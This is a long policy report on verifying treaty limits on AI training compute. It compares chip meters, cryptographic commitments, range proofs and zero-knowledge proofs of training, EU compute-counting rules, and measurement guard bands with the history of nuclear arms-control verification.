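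In the tests, a detector checked for gamma rays at energies characteristic of plutonium to establish that the container held some. A computer used the same type of measurement to calculate the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which had to be below 0.1. If weapon-grade plutonium is 93% plutonium-239 and the rest is all plutonium-240, the ratio is about 0.075, so the material would pass this test. A second instrument counted neutrons, and the computer combined that count with the isotope ratio to estimate the mass, which had to be above an agreed minimum.

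The minimum mass is a reporting threshold like those in a compute agreement. If it were 1 kg, containers with 2 kg and 4 kg would both pass, and the inspector could not tell them apart. Publishing a minimum just below the mass of a real component would roughly reveal that mass, but a very low minimum would let a state remove most of the plutonium and still pass. The experts expected to need different minimums for different stocks.

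The detectors still recorded everything the host wanted to hide, so the designers put them behind an "information barrier", a combination of sealed equipment and strict procedures. The barrier showed the inspector only the result of each test, and it was also meant to stop the host from tampering with the equipment.

The host had to be confident that the device wouldn't reveal secret information, and the inspectors had to be confident that its results were correct. If Russia had built it, the inspectors could not have been sure that it didn't show a pass for every container. If the IAEA or the United States had built it, Russia could have suspected a hidden memory or transmitter. Inspectors can test a device on samples that they know should pass or fail. But once it has measured a secret component, the host has good reason not to let them take it away and open it. The two sides could build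 many identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to dismantle. Rigging a few of them would then be risky, but inspectors might still miss a well-hidden flaw in all of them.

In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that arms control researchers have worked on this problem for three decades and solved it only for the simplest electronics. He cites researchers who sabotaged a chip without adding any parts, by changing only how its silicon was treated during manufacture. The change was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

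The Trilateral Initiative lasted six years and held 98 joint events, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an IAEA symposium abstract. It produced a workable method and a draft model agreement but ended in 2002 after political priorities changed in Washington and Moscow. Scientists demonstrated a prototype of the device in 2009. A more recent list in Hiroshima for Peace's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions* still includes information barriers among the technologies that exist but need more development.

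### A pass-or-fail meter for chips

An equivalent for AI would count the operations that chips perform and display only whether the total is below the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews several designs. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but they were made for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. A more secure design would spread some 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Each circuit would deduct the chip's work from a licensed allowance. The review also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop such meters, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years.

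The meters' counts would also have to be added together. If the parties divided the limit of 10^26 FLOP equally among the example site's 20,000 chips, each chip could perform 5 × 10^21 operations. A legal run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP on half of the chips would then exceed the allowance of every chip it used. The chips would therefore have to send their counts to another device, and both states would have to trust that device as well.

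Hiding compute from a meter is also easier than faking plutonium was. The Trilateral device confirmed that a container held at least a minimum amount of plutonium, so a state gained nothing by keeping some away from it. A compute meter has to confirm that a run did not exceed a limit, and a state can lower the reading by moving some of the work to chips without meters.

### Commitments and range proofs

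Cryptography might reduce the need to trust an inspectorate or a device. The basic tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Once a state has published one, it can't change the number inside (binding), and nobody else can read the number until the state opens it (hiding).

A state can make a commitment with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. But if the state published only the fingerprint of "6.9 × 10^25", a rival could compute the fingerprints of all 360 two-digit figures from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP and see which one matched. The state therefore adds a long random number to the text before hashing it. To open the commitment later, it reveals the figure and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

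A range proof shows that a sealed number lies within certain bounds without revealing the number. It is a type of zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, someone could prove that their income is below $30,000 to qualify for a benefit, without disclosing the income itself (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025, *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*).

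For the example run, it is convenient to count in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the run is 69 units and the limit is 100. The state uses a commitment that allows arithmetic on sealed numbers:

C = g^69 × h^r

Here g and h are public numbers, r is a secret random number, and all the arithmetic takes place in a special number system in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from C to the exponents. Anyone can divide g^100 by C, which gives:

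g^100 ÷ C = g^31 × h^(−r)

The result is a commitment to 31, the distance between the run and the limit. The rival can compute this commitment but can't read the 31 inside it. The state must prove that the sealed distance isn't negative. It writes 31 as the seven-digit binary number 0011111, seals each digit separately, and proves that every sealed digit is either 0 or 1. It also proves that the digits, multiplied by 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to the sealed distance. Seven binary digits can represent only numbers from 0 to 127, so the distance can't be negative and the run can't exceed 100 units.

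If the state had sealed the true size of an illegal run of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, or 104 units, the distance would be −4. No combination of zeros and ones adds up to a negative number, so the state could not complete the proof. For legal runs, a proof about 69 units is indistinguishable from a proof about 12, so the rival learns only the flag.

But the state could run 104 units and seal the number 69. The range proof would still be valid, because it concerns only the sealed number. To be useful, the proof has to connect that number to what the chips did.

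### Proving what the chips did

The obvious way to make this connection is to prove every operation in the training run, but that takes a huge amount of computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving a single fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes on one data-centre chip for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, and this type of fine-tuning changes only a small part of the model.

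Proving something about the finished model takes less computation than proving how it was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a developer commits to a model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. The main operations in such a proof take 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion parameters, however long its training lasted. But the proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model, so it can't confirm how many FLOP the training used.

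*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a method that does cover the training itself. The developer would seal a complete record of the run and prove only randomly chosen pieces of it. Before training, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the training procedure, the data and the model's starting parameters, together with claims such as the maximum total FLOP. The auditor then picks some of the data at random. The developer performs one training step on it and proves that the step followed the sealed procedure.

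During training, the chips compute fingerprints of six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step. Separate devices on the network cables compute fingerprints of the traffic between servers. Without these devices, the developer could invent a consistent set of fingerprints for a run that never took place. The auditor can challenge any step, and the developer must then repeat it and prove that the results match the fingerprints. If at least 1% of the values in a result are wrong and the auditor samples 4,605 values, the chance of missing every wrong one is at most 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20.

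Each proof also carries a running count of the computation used so far. The FLOP in a step follow from the sealed description of the model, and the proof enforces two conditions:

total after this step = total after the previous step + FLOP in this step

total after this step ≤ declared maximum

Suppose the example run had a million steps. Each step would add 6.9 × 10^19 FLOP, and the counter would finish at 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the state had declared a maximum of 10^26 FLOP and kept training, it could not have produced valid proofs after about step 1.45 million.

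A state that wanted to use more computation than it declared could train a larger model, use more data or take more steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that each of these is fairly easy to catch. The parameters of a larger model would not fit the sealed description. Extra steps would produce more network traffic than the declared number would.

Extra data would be missing from the sealed dataset. If a state trained on α times as much data as it declared, each random check of a step's input would have a 1/α chance of landing on declared data, so Q checks would find the deception with probability:

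1 − (1/α)^Q

A state that passed off a run of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP as 6.9 × 10^25 in this way would have to use about 1.5 times the data it declared, and 12 checks would give the auditor a 99% chance of catching it. If the state declared just under 10^26, it would have to use only 1.04 times the declared data, and the auditor would need about 118 checks for the same chance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only the compute claim would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million run.

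### What the counter gives away

The protocol makes both the declared maximum and the running counter public. If every state declared the treaty limit of 10^26 FLOP as its maximum, a rival would learn nothing from it beyond what the flag shows. But a state that declared a maximum of 7 × 10^25 for the example run would come close to revealing how much compute the run used.

The counter reveals much more, since its final value is the amount of compute used. A rival that watched it during training would also see how fast the run progressed and when it paused. At the example site, the counter would rise by 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day, and a rival that knew the number of chips could calculate on the first day that utilisation was 40%. A state that used the protocol as described would therefore disclose more than if it reported one exact figure at the end.

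Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed the protocol mainly to protect the model's design. They say an outsider could infer only the model's number of layers and rough scale, and they argue that developers already have to disclose both under the rules the protocol serves. That is reasonable for domestic regulation, but a state may care more about hiding the amount of computation from a rival than about hiding the number of layers.

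The developer could hide the counter in a commitment at every step. The proof would then show that the new counter equals the old one plus the FLOP in the step, and a range proof would show that the new counter is still below the maximum. This should add little overhead, because the protocol already calculates the FLOP in each step from a private description.

The developer would have to seal the number of training steps as well as the counter. The published record has one entry for every step, so a rival that knew the rough size of the model could estimate the total from the number of entries. The auditor detects extra steps by comparing the number of entries with the network traffic, and that comparison would have to take place inside the proof. Published records would also need a standard length and a fixed timetable, like the reports discussed earlier. Alternatively, the developer could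 show the counter and the record only to an inspectorate, but then the rival would have to trust the inspectorate again.

### Cost and readiness

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the protocol would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result each time they repeat a step. Chips normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest, which changes the rounding. The group measured a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% from fixing the order, but on a much smaller model that ran on eight chips. They calculated most of the rest of the estimate.

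The group expects a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, if work on 13 open problems goes well. The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass, the part of each training step that works out how to change the parameters. Nobody has done this for a complete language model, even one with a million parameters, in the number format that chips use, and the group concedes that failure would force a redesign. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms a treaty would need.

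The first version would also leave out much of today's AI training. It does not cover mixture-of-experts models, such as the large Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which send each piece of text through only some of their parameters. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, or runs spread over several data centres, where different organisations may control the network links. Within a single data centre, the network devices can't detect traffic between chips in the same server.

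Accidental hardware faults are another difficulty. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without warning, roughly once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The example run's 48 million chip-hours would contain about 480 to 4,800 such errors, and a single error looks the same as deliberate tampering. Inspectors would need statistical tests to distinguish the two, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list these tests among the open problems.

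### Opening sealed records in a shared facility

Cankaya thinks states could have a workable system sooner if they used commitments without zero-knowledge proofs, at least at first. As in the Paris protocol, devices in the data centre compute fingerprints of the network traffic. The inspecting state receives only the fingerprints, and the host keeps the records. Later, the inspecting state picks some fingerprints at random, and the host must bring the matching records into an isolated facility on its own site.

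Each state has its own computer in the facility. Both computers check the records against the fingerprints, repeat the computation and compare results. A result leaves the facility only if the two computers agree. For a compute limit, that result could be just the word "below". The host can see everything the inspecting state's computer sends out, and the inspecting state doesn't rely on the host's computer for its answer.

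Using two computers avoids the worst difficulty of the Trilateral Initiative, where both sides had to trust the same device. In Cankaya's design, both sides need to trust only simple parts such as optical splitters, pieces of fused glass fibre that they can examine under a microscope. A small leak remains, because one computer can be programmed to disagree with the other as a yes-or-no signal. The two states would have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate before they investigate.

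Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a similar arrangement, but would have the host bring its records to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. He thinks existing "confidential computing", in which chip features isolate data during processing, is probably good enough for checks on commercial models. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have already demonstrated such a check. But companies did not design these features to withstand the American or Chinese government, so Harack wants a more secure version for state secrets. A neutral site may be easier for both sides to inspect, but under Cankaya's design confidential records never leave the host's premises, even in encrypted form.

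Cankaya would like the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. His working draft doesn't yet specify how to build the system securely or how to distinguish faults from cheating. He doubts that verifying total FLOP would be enough to prevent covert AI development. He wants evidence that identifies each piece of work, so that states could also verify rules about which models they run and for what purposes. An agreement that only limited training compute would need less evidence about declared work, although detailed records might help expose disguised work.

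### Work outside the proof

A valid proof doesn't cover chips that the state hasn't declared. As Xia and colleagues explain, it certifies only the exact statement that its designers wrote into it. The example state could prove that its declared run used 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP and still train a model with twice as much compute at a hidden site. Sealed records have the same limitation, because network devices record traffic only on the cables they are attached to. Domestic AI rules also leave undisclosed runs unchecked, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

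Hidden training could also make a proof about a declared run misleading. Suppose a state secretly trains a model with 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, then starts a declared run of the same size from that model. The proof would count only the declared 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, although the finished model would have taken 1.38 × 10^26 FLOP to train. To prevent this, the state would have to prove that the declared run started from random parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues discuss such a proof as a possible later addition, but their basic protocol doesn't include it.

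Inspectors would therefore still need a reliable inventory of chips and an account of how the state used them, like the compute accounting in the previous section. Cryptography can keep the details of that account private, but inspectors can't use it to find a data centre that the state hasn't declared.

### A published flag with a sealed figure

States could combine these methods without waiting for a complete proof of training. When a run ends, the state publishes the flag "below 10^26", a commitment to the exact amount, and a range proof that the committed amount matches the flag. It commits to the number of chips, the duration and the utilisation in the same way. The rival sees only the flag and random-looking numbers.

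The inspectorate then challenges some of the runs, a few at random and others because of satellite images or power data. For each one, the state opens its commitments to the inspectorate and provides the records behind them. The inspectorate compares the figures with the hardware and publishes only whether they match. If the state doesn't trust the inspectorate with the figures, it could open the commitments in a facility like Cankaya's.

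Because the state has sealed its figure in advance, it can't change the figure after learning what the inspectors know. Suppose it ran its chips at 60% utilisation but sealed a figure based on 40%. If the inspectors then produced power records indicating 60%, the state could not claim to have reported the higher figure.

The state would also disclose less than if it had to report every figure. On the assumptions used earlier, a flag gives 0.8 bits of information on average and a two-digit figure gives 8.2. If the inspectorate opened the sealed figure for one run in ten, chosen at random, it would learn an average of about 1.5 bits per run, while the rival would still learn only 0.8. However, the inspectorate could no longer see in advance which runs were near the limit. The state could use a second range proof to show which range contained the sealed figure, but the rival would then learn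 the range too.

Occasional challenges may be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptographic research that a state that wants to avoid exposure won't cheat if the chance of detection times the penalty for getting caught is greater than the expected gain. If the penalty were twenty times the expected gain, a detection chance above 5% would be enough. This assumes that both sides value the gain and the penalty in roughly the same way. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from one large run might accept a much higher risk of getting caught.

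A rival can also use sealed figures to check a limit on a state's total. Multiplying commitments of the type described above produces a commitment to the sum of the sealed numbers. If a state had sealed three runs of 69, 20 and 5 units, a rival could multiply the three commitments, and the state could then prove that the total was below 100 or open only the total of 94. The rival would not learn the size of any single run.

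The agreement would need to limit how many such questions a rival can ask. If the rival knew that a run was between 1 and 100 units and could demand range proofs at thresholds it chose, seven yes-or-no answers would identify the 69. The agreement would also need a rule for commitments that a state can't or won't open. A state might honestly lose the secret random number, but it could also claim to have lost it whenever the sealed figure was false. Negotiators would probably have to treat a failure to open as a violation, or at least as grounds for a full inspection of the site. They would probably also have to require each state to store backup copies of its random numbers.

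## What happens when the true amount is close to the line?

The example run of 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP is far enough below the limit of 10^26 that small disagreements about its size don't matter. A run of 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP would also be legal, but an honest state and an honest inspector could easily disagree about whether it was under the limit. They might include different work in the total, their measurements might be a few percent off, or the inspector might have a forecast that the state has since changed. The treaty can define which work counts, but some measurement error will remain, so the parties have to decide how large an apparent excess to tolerate. They also need separate reports for planned and final totals.

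### What counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed official counting rules. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. When checking a model against the 10^25 FLOP threshold, developers should generally count all computation that contributes to its capabilities. The table shows the main cases.

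| Computation | Counts towards the total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model for the new one to imitate | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |
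| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |
| Testing the model, and experiments that fail | No |

Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips can work with numbers of different lengths, such as 16 or 8 binary digits (bits), and an H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the example state had trained in 8-bit arithmetic with the same chips, duration and utilisation, its total would have been 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the limit. Under a treaty that counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, the total would still be 6.9 × 10^25.

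Suppose a state uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training. If recomputation adds 25%, the chips perform 1.13 × 10^26 operations, but the European rule doesn't count the repeated operations, so the total stays at 9 × 10^25. A developer could easily include them by accident, because the guidelines let developers estimate the total from the hardware, and a utilisation figure taken from the chips' own counters would include repeated operations.

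Failed experiments don't count if the developer discards the results and only people learn from them. The guidelines don't mention a run that crashes and restarts from an earlier saved version of the model. The developer could reasonably leave out the lost work, since the final model contains none of it, but an inspector with a power meter would still detect it. At the example site, five lost days would be 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

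Synthetic data, or training material written by a model, can make a larger difference. A model with 500 billion active parameters needs about 10^12 FLOP to produce one token. Suppose the state generates 10 trillion tokens and trains on the best trillion. The guidelines count the compute used to generate all 10 trillion, because the state had to generate them to find the best. That adds 10^25 FLOP and brings the total exactly to the limit. If the state published the data, the guidelines would apparently let it leave out all 10^25 FLOP, because it might be impossible to tell the data from other public material.

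The EU counts fine-tuning compute. Heim and Koessler would have left it out as too small to matter, but it has since grown. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to post-training. If the state's run had the same share, its total would be 1.13 × 10^26 FLOP, and the run would be illegal only if fine-tuning counted.

How an earlier model counts toward a new model's total depends on how the developer uses it. Suppose a state trains one model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a second with 3 × 10^25. If the second model starts from the parameters of the first, its total is 1.2 × 10^26. If it learns by imitating the first model's answers, a method called distillation, its total is only 3 × 10^25 plus the computation used to generate any private training data. A rival worried about capabilities might not see why the two totals should differ so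 much.

Even within the EU, one model can have two correct compute totals. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold that indicates a general-purpose model, developers count only computation that directly changes the parameters. They use a broader rule for the 10^25 threshold.

### When someone else modifies the model

A developer's later work on its own model counts towards the same total. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it makes a significant change. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. For a model trained with 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

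The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third at present.

A model can cross a threshold under this rule without anyone having to report it. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. But the addition is less than a third of the original compute, so on a literal reading the second company has no duty to notify, and the first isn't responsible for the second company's work. This may be tolerable in a domestic rule, because the Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk. A treaty limit would have a serious gap unless each developer had to count the compute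 that earlier developers had used on the same model.

Counting rules can also change quickly. The Commission's consultation draft of April 2025 proposed about 10^22 FLOP as the indicative threshold for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final text three months later used 10^23. The Commission says it may amend or withdraw the guidelines, and that the list of exclusions may change with technology. There is no clear sign of a revision so far. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, one of them probably a slip for 18 July 2025, but describes the same 10^23 criterion. A treaty whose rules could change would have to state which version applied to a training run already under way.

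### How well inspectors can measure it

Even with an agreed counting rule, the figure will be uncertain. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%, but asks for two significant figures in the developer's notification. If a developer reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the true amount could therefore be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. With the same margin and a limit of 10^26 FLOP, any estimate between 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26 would leave it unclear whether the run was legal.

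Suppose inspectors do better and measure runs with a standard error of 10^25 FLOP, or 10% of the limit. If the errors are random and follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of readings will be within one standard error of the true amount. For a legal run of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the distance to the limit is:

(10^26 − 9.5 × 10^25) ÷ 10^25 = 0.5 standard errors

A normally distributed reading is more than 0.5 standard errors too high 31% of the time. If inspectors treated every reading above 10^26 as a violation, they would wrongly accuse this state almost one time in three.

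They could instead use a guard band, a margin above the limit within which a reading doesn't count as a violation. The table compares a cutoff at the limit with one at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| True amount (FLOP) | Chance of a reading above 10^26 | Chance of a reading above 1.2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 × 10^25 | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 9.5 × 10^25 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 × 10^26 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 84% | 16% |
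| 1.2 × 10^26 | 98% | 50% |
| 1.4 × 10^26 | Almost 100% | 98% |

The guard band protects honest states because a run exactly at the limit is two standard errors below the new cutoff, so inspectors would wrongly flag it only 2.3% of the time. But a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, 10% over the limit, is one standard error below the cutoff and would go undetected 84% of the time. Inspectors could reliably catch only runs of about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP or more.

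Without the guard band, a state that wanted to keep its risk of a false accusation to 2.3% would have to stop at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth below the treaty limit. Wherever the parties put the cutoff, the largest run with a risk that low is four standard errors below the smallest run that inspectors would catch 98% of the time. Moving the cutoff trades false accusations against missed violations, and only better measurement reduces both. With a standard error of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a cutoff at 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP would still keep honest states' risk to 2.3% and would catch a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP 98% of the time.

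If the parties thought a run of 10^26 FLOP was itself dangerous, they could keep the wider guard band and write a lower limit into the treaty. With the original standard error, a limit of 6 × 10^25 and a cutoff of 8 × 10^25 would catch a 10^26 FLOP run 98% of the time, but the lower limit would make the example run illegal.

A guard band of 20% may give a state less advantage than it seems. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a state would gain about as much from using 20% more computation as from waiting two months for better algorithms. The guard band would matter more if the parties wanted to stop a particular model from appearing even two months early.

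Statistics can show what errors each cutoff would lead to, but governments have to choose one. In early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviets offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Daley's article in War on the Rocks describes each number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty the government would accept. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley recommends that the parties to a compute agreement decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

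These calculations also assume that errors are random. If inspectors made the same mistake at every site, such as underestimating how efficiently a certain chip works, all their readings would be wrong in the same direction, and a guard band designed for random errors could be too small. The United States had this problem when it estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests.

### The 150-kiloton limit

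The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 prohibited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests yielding more than 150 kilotons (150,000 tons of TNT). Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the delegations had instructions to leave the threshold blank in the draft for Nixon and Brezhnev to fill in at their Moscow summit.

Both sides knew that designers couldn't predict a weapon's yield exactly. In spring 1974 the Soviet Union suggested an understanding about mistakes, and the two governments worked it out in talks that autumn and in 1976. The Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reproduces the text, which says that neither side would treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as a violation but doesn't define "slight". Either side could ask for consultations about such breaches. The United States added that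 it would review each one to make sure it wasn't part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

It also dealt only with errors in predicting the yield. The later dispute was mostly about errors in measuring it from abroad.

American scientists estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests from their seismic waves. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that the scientists had derived the relationship between wave size and yield from American and French tests and calibrated it for the Nevada test site. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, transmits waves strongly. Without a correction for geology, Soviet tests looked larger than they were.

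Seismic estimates of a test's yield also had random error. The State Department put it at a factor of two, so 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would lie between 75 and 300 kilotons. Most seismologists thought that newer methods could reduce this to a factor of about 1.5, or 100 to 225 kilotons. Part of the improvement came from combining independent measurements. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if each method is accurate to a factor of two, combining two methods reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Compute inspectors could combine power, network and chip records in the same way, provided that the errors were independent.

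To correct for the geological error, the treaty's original protocol required each side to supply geological data and the yields of some tests for calibration. But it would take effect only on ratification. According to its own account in *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the US government held the treaty back until 1976 because it considered the treaty incomplete without a companion on peaceful nuclear explosions. The Senate later withheld its consent, partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. Without ratification, the two sides did not exchange data that might have improved the measurements, although the protocol gave neither side a way to confirm the yields the other supplied.

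Both countries said in 1976 that they would observe the limit anyway, and American critics soon concluded that the Soviet Union was breaking it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) alleged Soviet violations, and in 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of tests were a "likely violation". Evernden and Marsh replied in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) that analysts had overestimated Soviet yields because they hadn't properly accounted for the geology.

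The Office of Technology Assessment also found little support for the accusation. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number appeared to exceed the limit. If a country carries out several tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the estimates should be higher. Statistical studies of all the Soviet tests concluded that the pattern was consistent with compliance.

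The office argued that random error did not give a cheat a safe margin either, because nobody could predict which way the error would go. With an uncertainty of a factor of two, a 300-kiloton test would appear legal about one time in 40, and two such tests would both appear legal about one time in 1,600. This is less reassuring for compute, because a state needs many tests to develop a series of warheads but might need only one illegal training run to get the model it wants. If a state trained one model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, inspectors using the 1.2 × 10^26 cutoff would have a 16% chance of catching it, compared with a 58% chance of catching at least one of five such models.

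Repeated runs also make a false alarm against an honest state more likely. A state that carried out 20 runs exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of at least one reading above that cutoff. A compute agreement could borrow the 1974 idea of allowing a small number of apparent breaches before anyone alleges a violation, but it should state how large those breaches may be and whether the allowance covers errors in measurement as well as in planning.

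### Measuring on site

The two countries eventually settled the dispute by letting each other measure tests up close. The American method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole beside the nuclear device. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the working part shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. The administration put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3, or 115 to 195 kilotons for a test at the limit. But foreign personnel had to bring equipment to the test site each time.

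In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, first in Nevada and then in Kazakhstan. Both countries could then compare the seismic signals with measurements made next to the explosion. Before the experiment, the Office of Technology Assessment had suggested using a few on-site measurements to calibrate the seismic method. It expected calibration to make seismic estimates about as accurate as those from CORRTEX, the on-site method, without requiring foreigners at every test.

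The new protocol of June 1990 gave on-site measurement a larger role. It provided for the cable method in tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, on-site inspection of those above 35 kilotons, and seismic monitoring. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed. The protocol was little used, because the Soviet Union had held its last test that October and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

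On-site measurement began at 50 kilotons, a third of the limit. A test planned just below that level would have had to produce three times its planned yield to break the treaty, which would be hard to explain as a prediction error. The seismic estimate would usually have been accurate enough to reveal the violation.

Inspectors of compute could calibrate their instruments with far fewer resources. A state could run a short training job of known size at each site while inspectors recorded the power use and network traffic. One day of work at the example site is about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.7% of the limit. The calibration would correct for peculiarities of the site. However, a state might run the test job less efficiently than its real ones, which would lead inspectors to underestimate the real totals.

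### Planned and final totals

The operator of a training run can track its total compute over weeks or months and stop it before it crosses the line, whereas a nuclear test releases its entire yield at once. Suppose the example state plans a 130-day run at 40% utilisation, totalling 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If its engineers raise utilisation to 45%, the same schedule would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^26. The state should notice this long before day 130 and end the run a few days early. It therefore has less excuse for an accidental breach than a state conducting a nuclear test had, and an agreement could reasonably allow less for forecasting errors than for measurement errors.

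The guidelines tell EU developers to estimate total computation before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate meets the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, they must keep checking both actual and expected computation during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission once they know the model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know this one to three weeks before the final pre-training run starts.

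The wording makes a large difference if a state extends a run. Suppose 10^26 FLOP is a reporting line rather than a limit, and on day 90 the example state decides to train for 150 days instead of 100. The run will cross the line on day 145 and finish at 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the European rule, the state has to report by day 104, two weeks after its decision, which gives its rival about six weeks' warning before the run crosses the line. If the two weeks began only at the crossing, the state could wait until day 159, nine days after training had finished.

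The European wording is weak because inspectors can't easily tell when a state knew something. The state might have decided on the extension on day 60 and recorded it on day 90. An agreement could also require a notice whenever the running total reached a fixed share of the line. At 80%, the notice for this run would be due on day 116, whatever the state had planned.

The total can change after training ends, through further work or recounting. The Act's preamble counts activities that improve a model before deployment, but the guidelines treat later development by the same company as part of the same model and expect the company to keep monitoring the total. A model could therefore cross the threshold through an update a year after its release. Erben and colleagues recommend notifications when the developer commits the computing power, when training is complete, and when the model is final.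 They also warn that it becomes harder to say where one run ends as developers train models continuously or in many stages.

A treaty could require a first report giving the planned total and a second giving the total at the end of the run, with a fixed period for corrections. Any later training would need its own report, which would include the earlier total. Inspectors could then distinguish a changed plan from a corrected measurement and ask different questions about each.

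### How each form handles a correction

Suppose a state reports a run of 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP and then finds that it left out some synthetic data. The correct total is 1.01 × 10^26, a change of 3%. If it had reported only a flag, the correction would change "below" to "above", and a rival would see the state retract its claim of compliance without knowing whether the error was 3% or 300%.

With bins, measurement error can put a run on the wrong side of any edge. If run sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and measurements have a standard error of 10%, inspectors would put about 3.5% of runs in the wrong bin when each bin spans a factor of ten. Halving the bins' width on that scale would double the share to about 7%. Most of these mistakes would be harmless, because only one or two edges would have legal consequences. But the parties would have to agree that a measurement in the next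 bin isn't in itself evidence of cheating.

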